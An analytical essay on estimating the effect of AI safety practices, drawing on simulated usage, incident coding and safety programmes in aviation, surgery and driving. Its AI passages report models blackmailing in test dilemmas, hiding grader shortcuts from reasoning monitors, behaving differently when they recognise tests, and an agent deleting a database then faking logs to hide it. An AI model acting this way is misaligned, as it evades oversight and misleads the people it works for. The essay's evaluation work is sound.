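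Agents are harder to simulate because their tools read and change things outside the conversation. Testing an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the tools' responses in a sample drawn from about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used a coding agent. At first, another model asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, after the researchers gave the model simulating the tools the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

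Outside evaluators don't have a company's conversations, but they can use a public collection. With 100,000 conversations per model from WildChat, collected in 2023 and 2024, the average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold with OpenAI's recent data. An error of 2.44-fold is small enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but too large to measure a modest change in how often a failure occurs.

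### Simulating a model with and without a practice

Williams and colleagues compared successive models, but a developer could use the same method to compare one model with and without a practice. The developer would run both versions on the same conversations and calculate the relative reduction from the two simulated rates.

An error that changes the failure rates with and without the practice by the same factor doesn't affect the estimated percentage reduction. Suppose the true rates are 20 failures per 100,000 replies without the practice and eight with it, a reduction of 60%. A simulation that catches a third of failures in either version will show rates of 6.7 and 2.7, which is still a 60% reduction. Errors of two- to fivefold, which were within the usual range for OpenAI's forecasts, would make such a simulation unreliable for estimating the incident rate but wouldn't necessarily distort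 the estimated reduction. If the simulation instead catches half the failures without the practice and a third with it, it will show 10 and 2.7 and overstate the reduction as 73%.

The published rates for successive models allow a rough check of how much the simulation's errors cancel when two models are compared. The simulation estimated harassment at about half its real rate for both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but its estimated fall of 15% between them was close to the real fall of 20%. For sexual content, it estimated a fall of 33% between the same models, while the real rate rose by 67%. Across all 27 such comparisons, the median error was about 1.55-fold for the newer model's simulated rate and about 1.4-fold for the simulated ratio between the two models' rates, so the errors cancelled only a little.

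This check may overstate the method's error. Two versions of one model probably share more of the simulation's errors than two different models do, and the real rates also reflect changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues found that rates within one model's period of use often varied more from week to week than between neighbouring models. But if the ratio for a practice were also off by a factor of 1.4, the real reduction could be anywhere from 44% to 71% when the simulated reduction was 60%. For a simulated reduction of 20%, the real effect could be anywhere from a 43% reduction to a 12% increase, so the method would be little use for small effects.

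The method also cannot measure rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, and the ratio of two such counts would be meaningless. Testing for the most severe harms still requires provoking failures deliberately, which brings back the problem of the artificial mix.

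The method also covers only practices that change the model's replies, such as training or an output filter, so it can't estimate the effect of an audit rule or a reporting duty. Each simulation covers a single reply, so it misses users who rephrase a refused request until they get an answer. The researchers saw no meaningful improvement in early experiments with longer simulations, but they were forecasting how new models would behave, not testing a safeguard that people have a reason to get around.

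### Two improvements that misled

A practice can also improve a test score without making the model safer elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Anthropic, where tests put a model in fictional dilemmas in which it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things in 22% of cases on average. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well reduced the rate to 15%. When the training answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to 3%, and with almost three times as much of this material, it fell to about 1%.

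The drop from 22% to 1% is a relative reduction of 95%, but training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in automated audits of other situations. If only a tenth of real incidents resembled the test and the training had no effect on the rest, it would reduce incidents by 9.5% overall.

Another practice improved the test score by the same amount but carried over better. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. These conversations look unlike the test, where the AI itself must choose what to do. The model improved as much on the test with about 1/28 as much training material, and it also did better in the audits, a difference nobody could have seen from the test score alone.

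A test that predicts misbehaviour in ordinary models may stop doing so once a developer trains a model on cases like it. Pearl and Bareinboim discuss the medical version of this problem. Doctors may find that cholesterol predicts heart disease and start using it to judge treatments. Drug makers then look for ways to lower cholesterol directly, and cholesterol may no longer reliably predict disease. The people estimating a practice's effect should therefore withhold some tests from the people developing it, and those tests should differ in kind from the ones used for training.

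In a case at Google, the practice interfered with the measurement. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means satisfying the automatic grader without properly doing the task. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so a 61% fall in open discussion of shortcuts was not reliable evidence of improvement.

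The model mentioned 88.8% of its shortcuts at the start and 63.6% at the end, so a monitor that reads the reasoning would show a 28% reduction even if the model took exactly as many shortcuts as before. Shortcuts probably became more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, says that features of the finished work that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common during the run. In a similar run without the penalty on visible reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The run with the penalty was small, and Google did not use it for any released model.

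Dividing one rate by the other doesn't remove this error, because the practice changes the chance of detection:

measured ratio = true ratio × (detection with the practice ÷ detection without it)

Testers can protect themselves by measuring failures in a way the practice doesn't affect. In Google's case, that meant examining the finished work instead of the model's description of what it was doing.

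### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. OpenAI says this has already influenced the results of alignment tests on its models. Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are by showing GPT-5.2 complete records of its own conversations and tasks and asking whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It classed 98.9% to 100% of the records from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Tests were often recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions.

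A model that recognises a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted, so the researchers also searched its reasoning. In two groups of alignment tests, it explicitly considered that someone might be testing its alignment in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in ordinary use. Recognition may also be growing. *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's report, says that model is much more aware of being tested than its predecessors, with mixed evidence on how much this affects the results.

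Recognising a test changes the relative reduction only if it changes the effect of the practice. If recognition halves a model's failure rate both with and without the practice, the relative reduction stays the same. But suppose a model fails in 10% of cases without the practice, whether or not it recognises the test. With the practice, it fails in 1% of the cases it recognises as tests and 8% of the others. The reduction will be 89% in a test that the model recognises 99% of the time, but about 24% in ordinary use, where it suspects a test 5% of the time.

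Recognizing a test can make a model look less safe than it is, though people often assume the opposite. *models may behave worse when eval aware* reports that Google's Gemini sometimes misbehaved more when it noted that a scenario was contrived. It tended to treat such scenarios as puzzles that called for an unconventional solution, or as simulations without consequences.

*Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a related experiment at Anthropic, where Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. The model cheated freely on graded work but was no worse than the ordinary version at refusing to help with a terrorist plot or to "go rogue". It helped with the plot or went rogue only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. An openly graded test would therefore greatly overstate how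 often this model helps terrorists in ordinary use, and would also overstate how many such incidents a safeguard could prevent.

Testers can reweight for whether the model recognises a test, as they do for other differences between tests and ordinary use. They would measure the practice's effect separately in cases where the model shows signs of suspecting a test and in cases where it doesn't, then combine the results in the proportions found in ordinary use. This requires enough cases that the model doesn't recognise as tests, which replayed conversations can supply for common failures. The practice must also not change the model's suspicions or its readiness to mention them. Training can alter what a model writes in its reasoning without the developer intending it, as the Google run shows.

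## Asking whether the practice would have prevented past incidents

An analyst can collect past incidents that happened without a practice and judge, for each one, whether the practice would have stopped it. This method is called counterfactual coding, and it needs no exposure figure. It uses failures that actually harmed someone, while tests before release use failures that testers provoke or simulate.

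The crudest version divides the number of preventable incidents by the total. A fuller version is

relative reduction = c × Σ wᵢ vᵢ rᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the number of real incidents that recorded case i stands for, vᵢ is the judged chance that the practice would have stopped the case if it worked as designed, and rᵢ is the chance that it works when needed. Coverage, c, is assumed to be the same for every kind of incident.

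Suppose the practice is a rule that a person must approve every deletion by an AI agent, and the reviewer is attentive enough 80% of the time.

| Recorded case | Real incidents like it (w) | Stopped if the rule works (v) | Rule works when needed (r) | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes a live database | 10 | 1 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Agent replaces files with faulty versions | 60 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 24 |
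| Agent reveals a password | 30 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The three judgements average 50%. Weighting by frequency and reliability gives 32 incidents out of 100, and 50% coverage lowers that to 16.

### Fifty-two incidents and a figure of 77%

Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, applied the crude version to 52 publicly reported incidents involving AI agents and language models. The incidents date from March 2016, when Microsoft launched its chatbot Tay, to January 2026. For each one, they judged whether layered runtime safeguards could have blocked or contained it. These safeguards are controls outside the model that operate while it runs, such as permission checks, filters, monitors and sandboxes that limit what an agent can reach.

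They judged 40 incidents fully preventable and 11 partly mitigable. They attributed only one incident, involving Meta's game-playing AI CICERO, mainly to the model's internal goals. Some of the judgements are easy. For example, a coding agent deleted a database during a freeze on code changes, then created 4,000 fake users and false logs that hid the deletion. A permission check that rejected deletions during a freeze would have prevented the deletion.

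Forty out of 52 is 77%, but this isn't a forecast of the reduction in incidents, because the researchers asked what a functioning safeguard could have done, which assumes 100% reliability and coverage. They also drew on cases that somebody had chosen to publish. Suppose preventable incidents are three times as likely to be published as others, perhaps because a deleted database leaves a clear trace. After correcting for this, the 40 preventable cases count as only 13.3, against 12 others, and the preventable share falls to 53%.

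| Assumption added | Share of incidents prevented |
|---|---|
| Safeguards stop every incident judged fully preventable | 77% |
| Preventable incidents are three times as likely to be published | 53% |
| Safeguards work in 80% of the cases they could stop | 42% |
| Safeguards cover 60% of incidents | 25% |

These discounts are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to each of them. If preventable incidents were a third as likely to be published as others, the final figure would be 44%. The 80% could also be too high or too low. Yang's fixed rules caught 87% of bad actions on familiar tasks but only 47% on unfamiliar ones. Using 47% instead of 80% lowers the table's result to 15%.

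The table gives no credit for the 11 mitigable incidents because they would still have happened, but an estimate of harm should give them some. Transport Scotland's *Appendix B* describes a way to record both effects for fatal road crashes. Assessors rate from 0 to 4 how confident they are that a countermeasure would have avoided the collision, and separately that it would have made the collision much less severe. They then combine the scores. An estimate of incidents should keep the two scores separate, because a measure that would never avoid a crash but would certainly make it much less severe (0 and 4) gets the same total as one that would probably do both (2 and 2).

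The coder must also decide which event the practice is supposed to prevent. Ng and colleagues examined 32 further cases in which an AI system wrongly reported success, and judged that a check for evidence, such as rerunning a program's tests, would have exposed the false report. But if the agent had already deleted something, only an earlier barrier could have prevented the damage. An evidence check would therefore count as preventing the database case only if the coder defines the incident as the cover-up rather than the deletion.

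### What incident reports leave out

The method assumes that the practice was absent when the incident happened. If a company had a filter that failed, the case is evidence that filters are unreliable. But a coder who doesn't know about the filter may count the case as one a filter would have prevented.

News reports are a poor source for this kind of detail. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, used a language model to extract the responses described in 9,705 articles from three incident databases. They found responses in 6,893 articles. The other 29% mentioned none, though a company may have acted without a journalist reporting it.

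The researchers then gave the responses 23,994 labels. About 40% of the labels were of types missing from an existing list of safety measures compiled from published frameworks. The new types include withdrawing features, lawsuits and compensation. Another is "avoidance and denial", where a company rejects responsibility without fixing anything, so recorded responses can't all be counted as safety improvements.

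The study classifies responses to incidents but doesn't measure whether they worked. Many of the responses also provide little evidence about prevention. For example, Air Canada suspended its chatbot after it invented a refund policy that cost the airline about $482 in refunds. Suspending a chatbot stops future mistakes, but it doesn't show whether a less drastic safeguard would have prevented the original one.

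Incident records also omit most of the occasions when a safeguard worked. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries systematically collect near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. Records of near misses could help estimate a safeguard's reliability. If a filter caught 90 dangerous commands and missed 10, its reliability on those commands was 90%, but a database of harms would contain at most the 10 misses.

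Coders should be able to answer "cannot tell" when a report has too little detail to support a judgement. If ten of the 40 preventable cases were moved to that category, the preventable share would lie between 58% and 77%. A developer could narrow the range by using its own records of the agent's actions, its permissions and the safeguards in place at the time.

### Coders who know the ending

Hindsight makes prevention look easier than it was. Once people know that an agent deleted a database, a rule about deletions seems obvious. Beforehand, the company would have had to choose that rule from many possible ones and accept the interruptions it caused. The people coding incidents may also favour a practice they already support. Ng and colleagues argue for runtime safeguards, and they don't report in their paper's main text how often independent coders agreed.

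Blind coding reduces both problems. Someone writes down exactly what the practice does before anyone reads the incidents. Another person cuts off each incident account just before the harm and mixes in ordinary sessions that ended well. The coders then decide whether the practice would have intervened, without knowing which sessions went wrong. If the coders conclude that it would interrupt half of the harmless sessions, operators would probably switch it off, and its coverage would fall.

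Using several coders shows how much the answer depends on who gives it, but simple agreement can be misleading. Two coders who each call 77% of incidents preventable would agree 65% of the time even if they assigned the labels at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the coders agree on 80% of cases, kappa is about 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A high kappa wouldn't rule out an error that all the coders share.

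Control incidents can expose such an error. These are cases in which the practice was running as designed and the harm happened anyway. The analyst removes any mention of the practice and slips the cases in among the others. A coder who calls one preventable is wrong. If coders make this mistake in a share f of control incidents, and never overlook a case that really was preventable, then

true share = (coded share − f) ÷ (1 − f)

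If the coded share is 77% and f is 30%, the true share is 67%. The correction is rough, because incidents that got past a practice may be harder to judge than typical ones. It also requires controls from organisations that already use the practice, so for a wholly new practice the controls have to come from a similar one, such as an older filter of the same kind.

### How an aviation team scored measures in advance

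US airlines provide the most developed precedent. In February 1997, a White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years (Matthews, 2007, *A Stellar CAST*). Government agencies, airlines, manufacturers and pilots' unions worked towards it through the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. Its analysts went through past accidents event by event, identified what had contributed to each one, and proposed measures to address those problems. They scored the measures before deciding which to recommend.

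A sister body for smaller aircraft adopted the process, and the General Aviation Joint Steering Committee's *Loss of Control, Approach and Landing, Final Report* (2012) explains the scoring. "Power" combines how important a problem was in the accident with how well the measure would have solved it. "Confidence" is how strongly the analysts believe that people and equipment would perform as expected. "Applicability" is how often the problem recurs. The formula is

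overall effectiveness = power × confidence × applicability ÷ 36

On scales from 0 to 6, a measure that scores 5, 4 and 3 on the three factors gets an overall score of 1.7 out of 6. The factors correspond roughly to v, r and w in the formula for AI incidents. But the overall score doesn't mean that the measure would prevent 28% of accidents, because the scales are too imprecise to treat a 3 as exactly half the effect of a 6.

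Even experienced analysts interpreted "power" differently. Some scored the importance of the problem and others scored the strength of the measure, so a measure that did little about a major cause could score well. Later teams rated the two separately and then combined the ratings. A team had already scored measures against approach and landing accidents before this change, so those scores may reflect the confusion.

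The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Accident Reduction (ALAR) Joint Safety Implementation Team (JSIT)* (2001) used those scores to set priorities. Of 192 proposed measures, 171 had effectiveness scores, eight of them zero. A second team rated each measure's feasibility from 1 to 3, considering technology, cost, operations, timing, regulation and politics, and multiplied this rating by the effectiveness score. The team gave priority to the 13 of 20 projects that contained at least one measure scoring 5.1 or more out of 18. The combined score is useful for choosing projects but not for estimating their effects, because a cheap measure doesn't prevent more accidents than an equally effective expensive one.

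The general aviation committee also had a better sample than AI researchers do. It started with 279 approach and landing accidents from 2001 to 2010, drew cases at random for each of three aircraft types, and analysed the first 30 of each that were well documented. Another team later scored the proposed packages of measures from 0 to 1 against 30 randomly selected accidents. Random selection avoids the bias of press coverage, but it requires a nearly complete list of incidents, and no such list exists for AI.

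### Did the aviation forecasts come true?

In an overview from about 2008, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team projected that its 70 measures would reduce the risk of death in US commercial aviation by 74% by 2020. It also reported that the fatal accident rate had fallen by 82% between 1996 and 2007. The figures aren't directly comparable because they cover different periods and use different measures.

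The fall was larger than projected even though 23 of the 70 measures were unfinished. The projection implied that the full programme would leave 26% of the original risk, but only 18% of the original accident rate remained. Either the projection was too cautious or other changes reduced the rate by nearly another third. There is good reason to suspect other changes. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* attributes an 83% fall by 2007 to the team's measures, but *Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST)*, a fuller account, credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities along with the team's measures for an 83% fall from 1998 to 2008.

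The starting year matters too. In 1996, the crashes of a ValuJet flight and a TWA flight killed 340 people, and rates tend to fall after an unusually bad year whatever anyone does. The team used five-year averages, which reduce this effect but don't remove it.

After choosing a baseline, an evaluator still has to estimate how much of the improvement the measures caused. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, estimated that fatal commercial accidents could rise to nine a year by 2007 if flying grew as expected and the accident rate stayed the same. An 80% lower rate would leave about two a year. But newer aircraft would probably have lowered the rate anyway, so comparing the outcome with nine accidents would give the safety team credit for the effect of the newer aircraft.

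The Commercial Aviation Safety Team continued to make numerical forecasts. Its *Airplane State Awareness Joint Safety Implementation Team Final Report* (2014) drew on 18 accidents and incidents in which crews lost track of an aircraft's attitude, speed or energy. It predicted that 11 measures, if fully implemented, would reduce the risk of such events in the United States by about 70% by 2018 and 80% by 2025. Such a forecast is hard to check because these accidents are rare. If one happened every five years before the measures, a 70% reduction would leave one every 17 years and an 80% reduction one every 25 years, and several decades of records might not be enough to distinguish the two rates.

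### Replaying fatal crashes with an automated driver

Road safety researchers can sometimes use a simulation instead of the coder's judgement. They have long had to estimate the effects of systems that nobody has used. For example, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, once set up a task force to develop methods for estimating the benefits of collision-avoidance systems, because there was no field experience with them.

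Scanlon and colleagues (2021) took this approach furthest in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain*. They reconstructed how the vehicles moved before impact in 72 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's automated driver, which gave 91 simulations.

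| Driver replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one who started the conflict | 52 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| The one who had to respond | 39 | 82% | 10% | 8% |

In every unchanged case, another vehicle hit the automated car from behind. Across all 91 simulations, the automated driver avoided about 92% of the crashes. A car that doesn't speed or run red lights removes the cause of many crashes before it has to react to anything, which helps explain the perfect score in the first row. The simulations couldn't reveal crashes that only an automated driver would cause, since every case began with a human crash.

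Waymo's later driving provides a partial check. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed study by the company, compared its cars with human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate of crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse was 85% lower, and its rate of vehicle-to-vehicle intersection crashes with any reported injury was 96% lower. These rates include any new crashes that automation caused.

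The results support the replay's conclusion that the automated driver would prevent most serious crashes, but they don't test its 92% figure. The replay covered fatal crashes in one Arizona city, while the later study covered mostly non-fatal crashes in several cities, with newer software. The later study's 56.7 million miles are also too few to measure a reduction in deaths, because human drivers would cause fewer than one death over that distance at the recent US average of roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles.

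A developer with full logs could replay an AI agent's incident in a similar way. It would restore a copy of the system as it was just before the failure, then run the agent with and without the safeguard. It would repeat both tests many times because the agent may act differently on each run. If the agent deletes a database in 40 of 100 runs without the safeguard and in 4 of 100 with it, the safeguard prevents 90% of repetitions of that failure. Coders would still have to decide how many other incidents the case represents.

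### Incidents with no precedent

Neither coding nor replay covers a kind of failure that hasn't happened yet. In 2016 an analyst could have studied Tay's offensive messages without learning much about agents that delete databases. A practice designed around old incidents will tend to perform better on them than on new ones.

The analyst can measure part of this problem by splitting the records by date. For example, they might specify a practice using only incidents up to 2023, then judge which incidents from 2024 onwards it would have prevented. If the preventable share drops from 70% in the earlier records to 40% in the later ones, 70% was too optimistic for a forecast. The analyst can also count how many of the later incidents were of a kind that the earlier records didn't contain.

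The estimate can then account for that share. If 30% of future incidents will be of new kinds and the practice would prevent only 5% of those, a 25% reduction in familiar incidents becomes a 19% reduction overall. The 5% has to come from a causal model or expert judgement, since there are no past incidents of those kinds to code. The aviation team used past accidents to set its early priorities, then faced the same limit, and has since put more effort into detecting risks before they cause an accident.

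## What happened when other industries adopted new safety practices

Past incidents can show what a practice might have stopped, but not whether people will follow it, work around it or become careless because of it. Hospitals, carmakers and office managers have already seen how people respond to their safety practices. Researchers sometimes measured a practice in a small study and again in wide use, and the difference between the two results can help predict how well an AI practice will work outside the laboratory.

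### Turning an analogy into a number

If nobody has tested the AI practice at all, an analyst can borrow the effects of comparable practices directly. If a test exists, the analyst can instead borrow the share of an early result that survived in wide use:

share kept = relative reduction in wide use ÷ relative reduction in the early study

If a safeguard prevents 60% of failures in tests, and comparable practices kept half of their early effect, we would estimate that it prevents 30% of failures in ordinary use.

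The analyst should choose comparable practices by how they work, before looking at their results, to avoid picking the ones that give a welcome answer. The comparison should include studies that found no effect, and the spread of results gives a range for the estimate. The analyst then adjusts for how the AI practice differs from the others in its mechanism, how reliably people comply, whether an opponent adapts, and how fast the technology changes. The analyst should state each adjustment as a number and give a reason for it, so that others can dispute it.

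One mistake is to count non-compliance twice. If hospital staff often skipped a procedure, its measured effect across all patients already reflects the skipped cases. Multiplying that effect by a compliance rate would make the estimate too low.

### The surgical checklist

Staff using the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist confirm details aloud at three points in an operation, including the patient's identity and the number of sponges used. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 afterwards, at eight hospitals in eight countries. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, a relative reduction of 47%, and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, a relative reduction of 36%.

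Ontario then began requiring hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three-month periods before and after 101 hospitals adopted a checklist, covering more than 200,000 procedures. The death rate fell by about 8%, from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate fell by about 1%, from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The reductions in Ontario were about 18% as large as the early effect on deaths and 3% as large as the early effect on complications.

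Low statistical power explains only part of the difference. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, so the data are consistent with a worthwhile benefit but not with one close to 47%. In *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (Urbach, Dimick and colleagues, 2019), a debate between researchers from both studies, Haynes and Gawande objected that Ontario's figures included many outpatient procedures, such as eye surgery. But deaths among Ontario's inpatients also fell by only about 8%, from 1.71% to 1.58%.

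Haynes and Gawande put most weight on poor implementation. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* questions that figure. At one Dutch hospital, staff fully completed a compulsory checklist in only 39% of operations. Nearly all the Ontario hospitals ran some kind of educational programme, but the province didn't require team training. In South Carolina, inpatient deaths fell by 22% at hospitals that completed a voluntary programme with coaching and team training, but not at the others. This result supports the case for better implementation, although hospitals that finish a voluntary programme may have been improving anyway.

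Urbach and Dimick blame the design of the favourable studies. The eight-hospital study had no control group, and staff knew that researchers were watching their results. At one of the eight hospitals, the share of patients who received all six tracked safety steps barely changed, from 94.1% before the checklist to 94.2% afterwards, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better communication may have caused the fall, or the fall may have had nothing to do with the checklist. By 2019, one randomised trial had been published, covering two hospitals. It found fewer complications but no significant fall in deaths, and its analysis left out patients whose teams hadn't followed the checklist.

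Selective publication could also have made the checklist look more effective than it was. In Ontario, complications fell significantly at six hospitals and rose significantly at three. If just those six had published their results, the checklist would have looked like a consistent success.

*The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a review, lists a 36.6% reduction in deaths in Scotland, where the checklist was part of a wider safety programme. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviews 25 studies, including a British one in which the death rate fell from 1.9% to 1.6% and an American one in which it rose from 0.9% to 1%. Neither change was statistically significant.

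| Checklist study | Change in deaths |
|---|---|
| Eight hospitals | −47% |
| Scotland | −37% |
| South Carolina, hospitals that completed the programme | −22% |
| British orthopaedic patients | −16% |
| Ontario | −8% |
| American surgical patients | +11% |

The median reduction is 19%. But an analyst estimating the effect of a legal requirement might accept only results for whole populations, which leaves Scotland, Ontario and South Carolina as a whole. Researchers found no overall effect in South Carolina, and counting that result as zero lowers the median to 8%. The analyst can use Ontario's poor result as evidence about mandates without knowing what caused it, but the cause matters for predicting whether a mandate with proper training would do better.

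### Phishing training

Many companies send their employees fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial of this training among more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. The organisation sent ten different emails over eight months. Employees who clicked saw one of four kinds of lesson or, in the control group, an error page.

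Training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 5% to 14%). The average click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower with training. The organisation's separate annual security course showed no benefit, since employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it long before.

Low engagement probably explains much of the weak result. More than half of the lessons ended within ten seconds, whereas volunteers in one earlier laboratory study spent 15 minutes on training. Employees formally completed only 24% of the lessons. Those who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who received one but didn't complete it. The lesson may have caused that difference, or people who finish lessons may have been less likely to click anyway.

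The wording of the email affected clicks far more than the training did. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on an email about an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. A company that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in August would see clicks fall by 94%, even if its employees had learned nothing. An attacker who switched from the password email to the vacation email would get 17 times as many clicks, which would far outweigh the benefit of the training.

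Training can also reduce break-ins by a smaller percentage than it reduces clicks. Suppose it cuts the click rate from 14% to 12%, close to the averages in the trial, and an attacker who emails 20 employees needs only one of them to click. If employees click independently, the attacker's chance of success falls from 95% to 92%, so a 14% drop in clicks reduces successful attacks by only 3%.

### Vehicle stability control

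Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid. NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis FMVSS No. 126 Electronic Stability Control Systems* (2007) estimated that the technology prevented 35% of fatal single-vehicle crashes for cars and 67% for light trucks and vans, excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists or animals. The estimates came from models that adopted it early, mostly luxury ones, and the agency warned that these models might not represent other vehicles.

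*Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control* (Kahane, 2014) repeated the analysis for the regulator with 59 car models and 54 light truck and van models that had switched to the technology. It measured reductions of 37.8% for cars and 55.9% for light trucks and vans. This was the full predicted reduction for cars and 83% of the predicted reduction for light trucks and vans.

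Kahane had to separate the effect of the technology from differences in how much people drove each vehicle. He used a control group of crashes that stability control could hardly affect, such as those in which another driver hit a stationary car. For cars without the technology, there were 353 fatal rollovers and 1,437 control crashes. For cars with it, there were 98 and 986. The reduction is

1 − (98 ÷ 986) ÷ (353 ÷ 1,437) = 59.5%

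An AI developer without good usage figures could use the same method, comparing incidents a practice should prevent with incidents it can't affect.

The forecast was accurate partly because it was based on real crashes. In a driving simulator, drivers lost control in 50 of 180 dangerous situations without stability control and in 6 of 180 with it, a reduction of 88%. Applying that figure to fatal single-vehicle crashes would have greatly overstated the benefit. In a second simulator study, on wet roads, loss of control fell from 38% to 2%, but the number of crashes didn't change significantly.

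Even estimates based on real crashes were later revised. NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011–2015* (2017) notes that the agency's previous estimate for cars was 55%, before Kahane's larger sample lowered it to 37.8%.

Adoption also took time. The regulator expected stability control to save between 5,319 and 9,611 lives a year once every passenger vehicle had it. It estimated that the technology saved 1,949 lives in 2015. Every new car had stability control by model year 2012, but roughly half of the vehicles on the road still lacked it in 2014. The 2015 figure also leaves out collisions between vehicles and models on which the technology was optional. The agency calculated that figure from Kahane's percentages, so it isn't an independent check on the forecast.

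### How much of the drop was never real

An effect can appear to shrink in wide use because the early studies exaggerated it. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) examined this for "nudges", which are small changes, such as a reminder letter, that influence people without restricting their options or changing their financial incentives. It compared nudge trials in academic journals with 126 trials run by two American government teams, covering 23 million people. The teams' records included every trial they had run, whatever the result.

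Nudges raised the share of people who did the desired thing by an average of 8.7 percentage points in trials published in journals and by 1.4 points, or 16% as much, in government trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges themselves.

Small samples make selective publication worse because only a large estimate can reach statistical significance. According to DellaVigna and Linos's 2020 working paper, a typical treatment group in the journals had 484 people, enough to detect an effect of 6.3 percentage points reliably. An estimate from a trial of that size must be at least 4.4 points to be significant. If the true effect is 2 points and journals print only significant successes, every published estimate will be more than twice the true effect.

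Removing 70% of the gap lowers the published effect to about 3.6 points, and the government trials achieved 39% of that. The right discount for an AI practice therefore depends on where its test result came from. A 60% reduction should be discounted to 23% if a developer planned the test in advance and would have reported any outcome, and to about 10% if an analyst found the result in a literature made up mainly of successes.

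Both discounts are rough. The journal trials and the government trials tested different nudges, so the comparison doesn't follow the same practice from trial to wide use. The working paper's estimate of the corrected journal effect, 3.2 points, also has a standard error of 1.9. If the true effect were one standard error higher or lower, the government trials would have achieved between 27% and all of it.

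The researchers also asked people to predict the government results. The median forecast was 4 points, nearly three times the actual effect, but people who worked on nudges professionally predicted 1.95 points. This is a reason to ask people who have run similar practices in ordinary use to forecast an AI practice's effect, and not only people who have read about such practices.

### When people become less careful

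A practice can also lose some of its effect because people feel safer and take more risks, which economists call risk compensation. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had cancelled out the benefit of the 1960s car safety rules in this way. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the required equipment, but he found no overall reduction. Some of his data suggested that the rules had saved people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths.

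Later evidence doesn't support compensation on that scale. In a 2003 study of American seat belt laws, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that wearing belts reduced total traffic deaths, though by less than the regulator had assumed. They found no significant sign that it made drivers more careless. The evidence on stability control is similar. If it had led people to drive much more dangerously, vehicles that had it should have hit more pedestrians. Kahane found a 4.7% increase in fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and others outside vehicles, but it was not statistically significant. Fatal collisions between vehicles in which the driver was at fault fell by 16%.

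Drivers may still have compensated somewhat, but the measured crash reductions already include most of the effect on the drivers themselves. Stability control may also cause little compensation because drivers often don't notice it working. People can compensate only for protection they know about, and companies usually know which safeguards their AI agents have.

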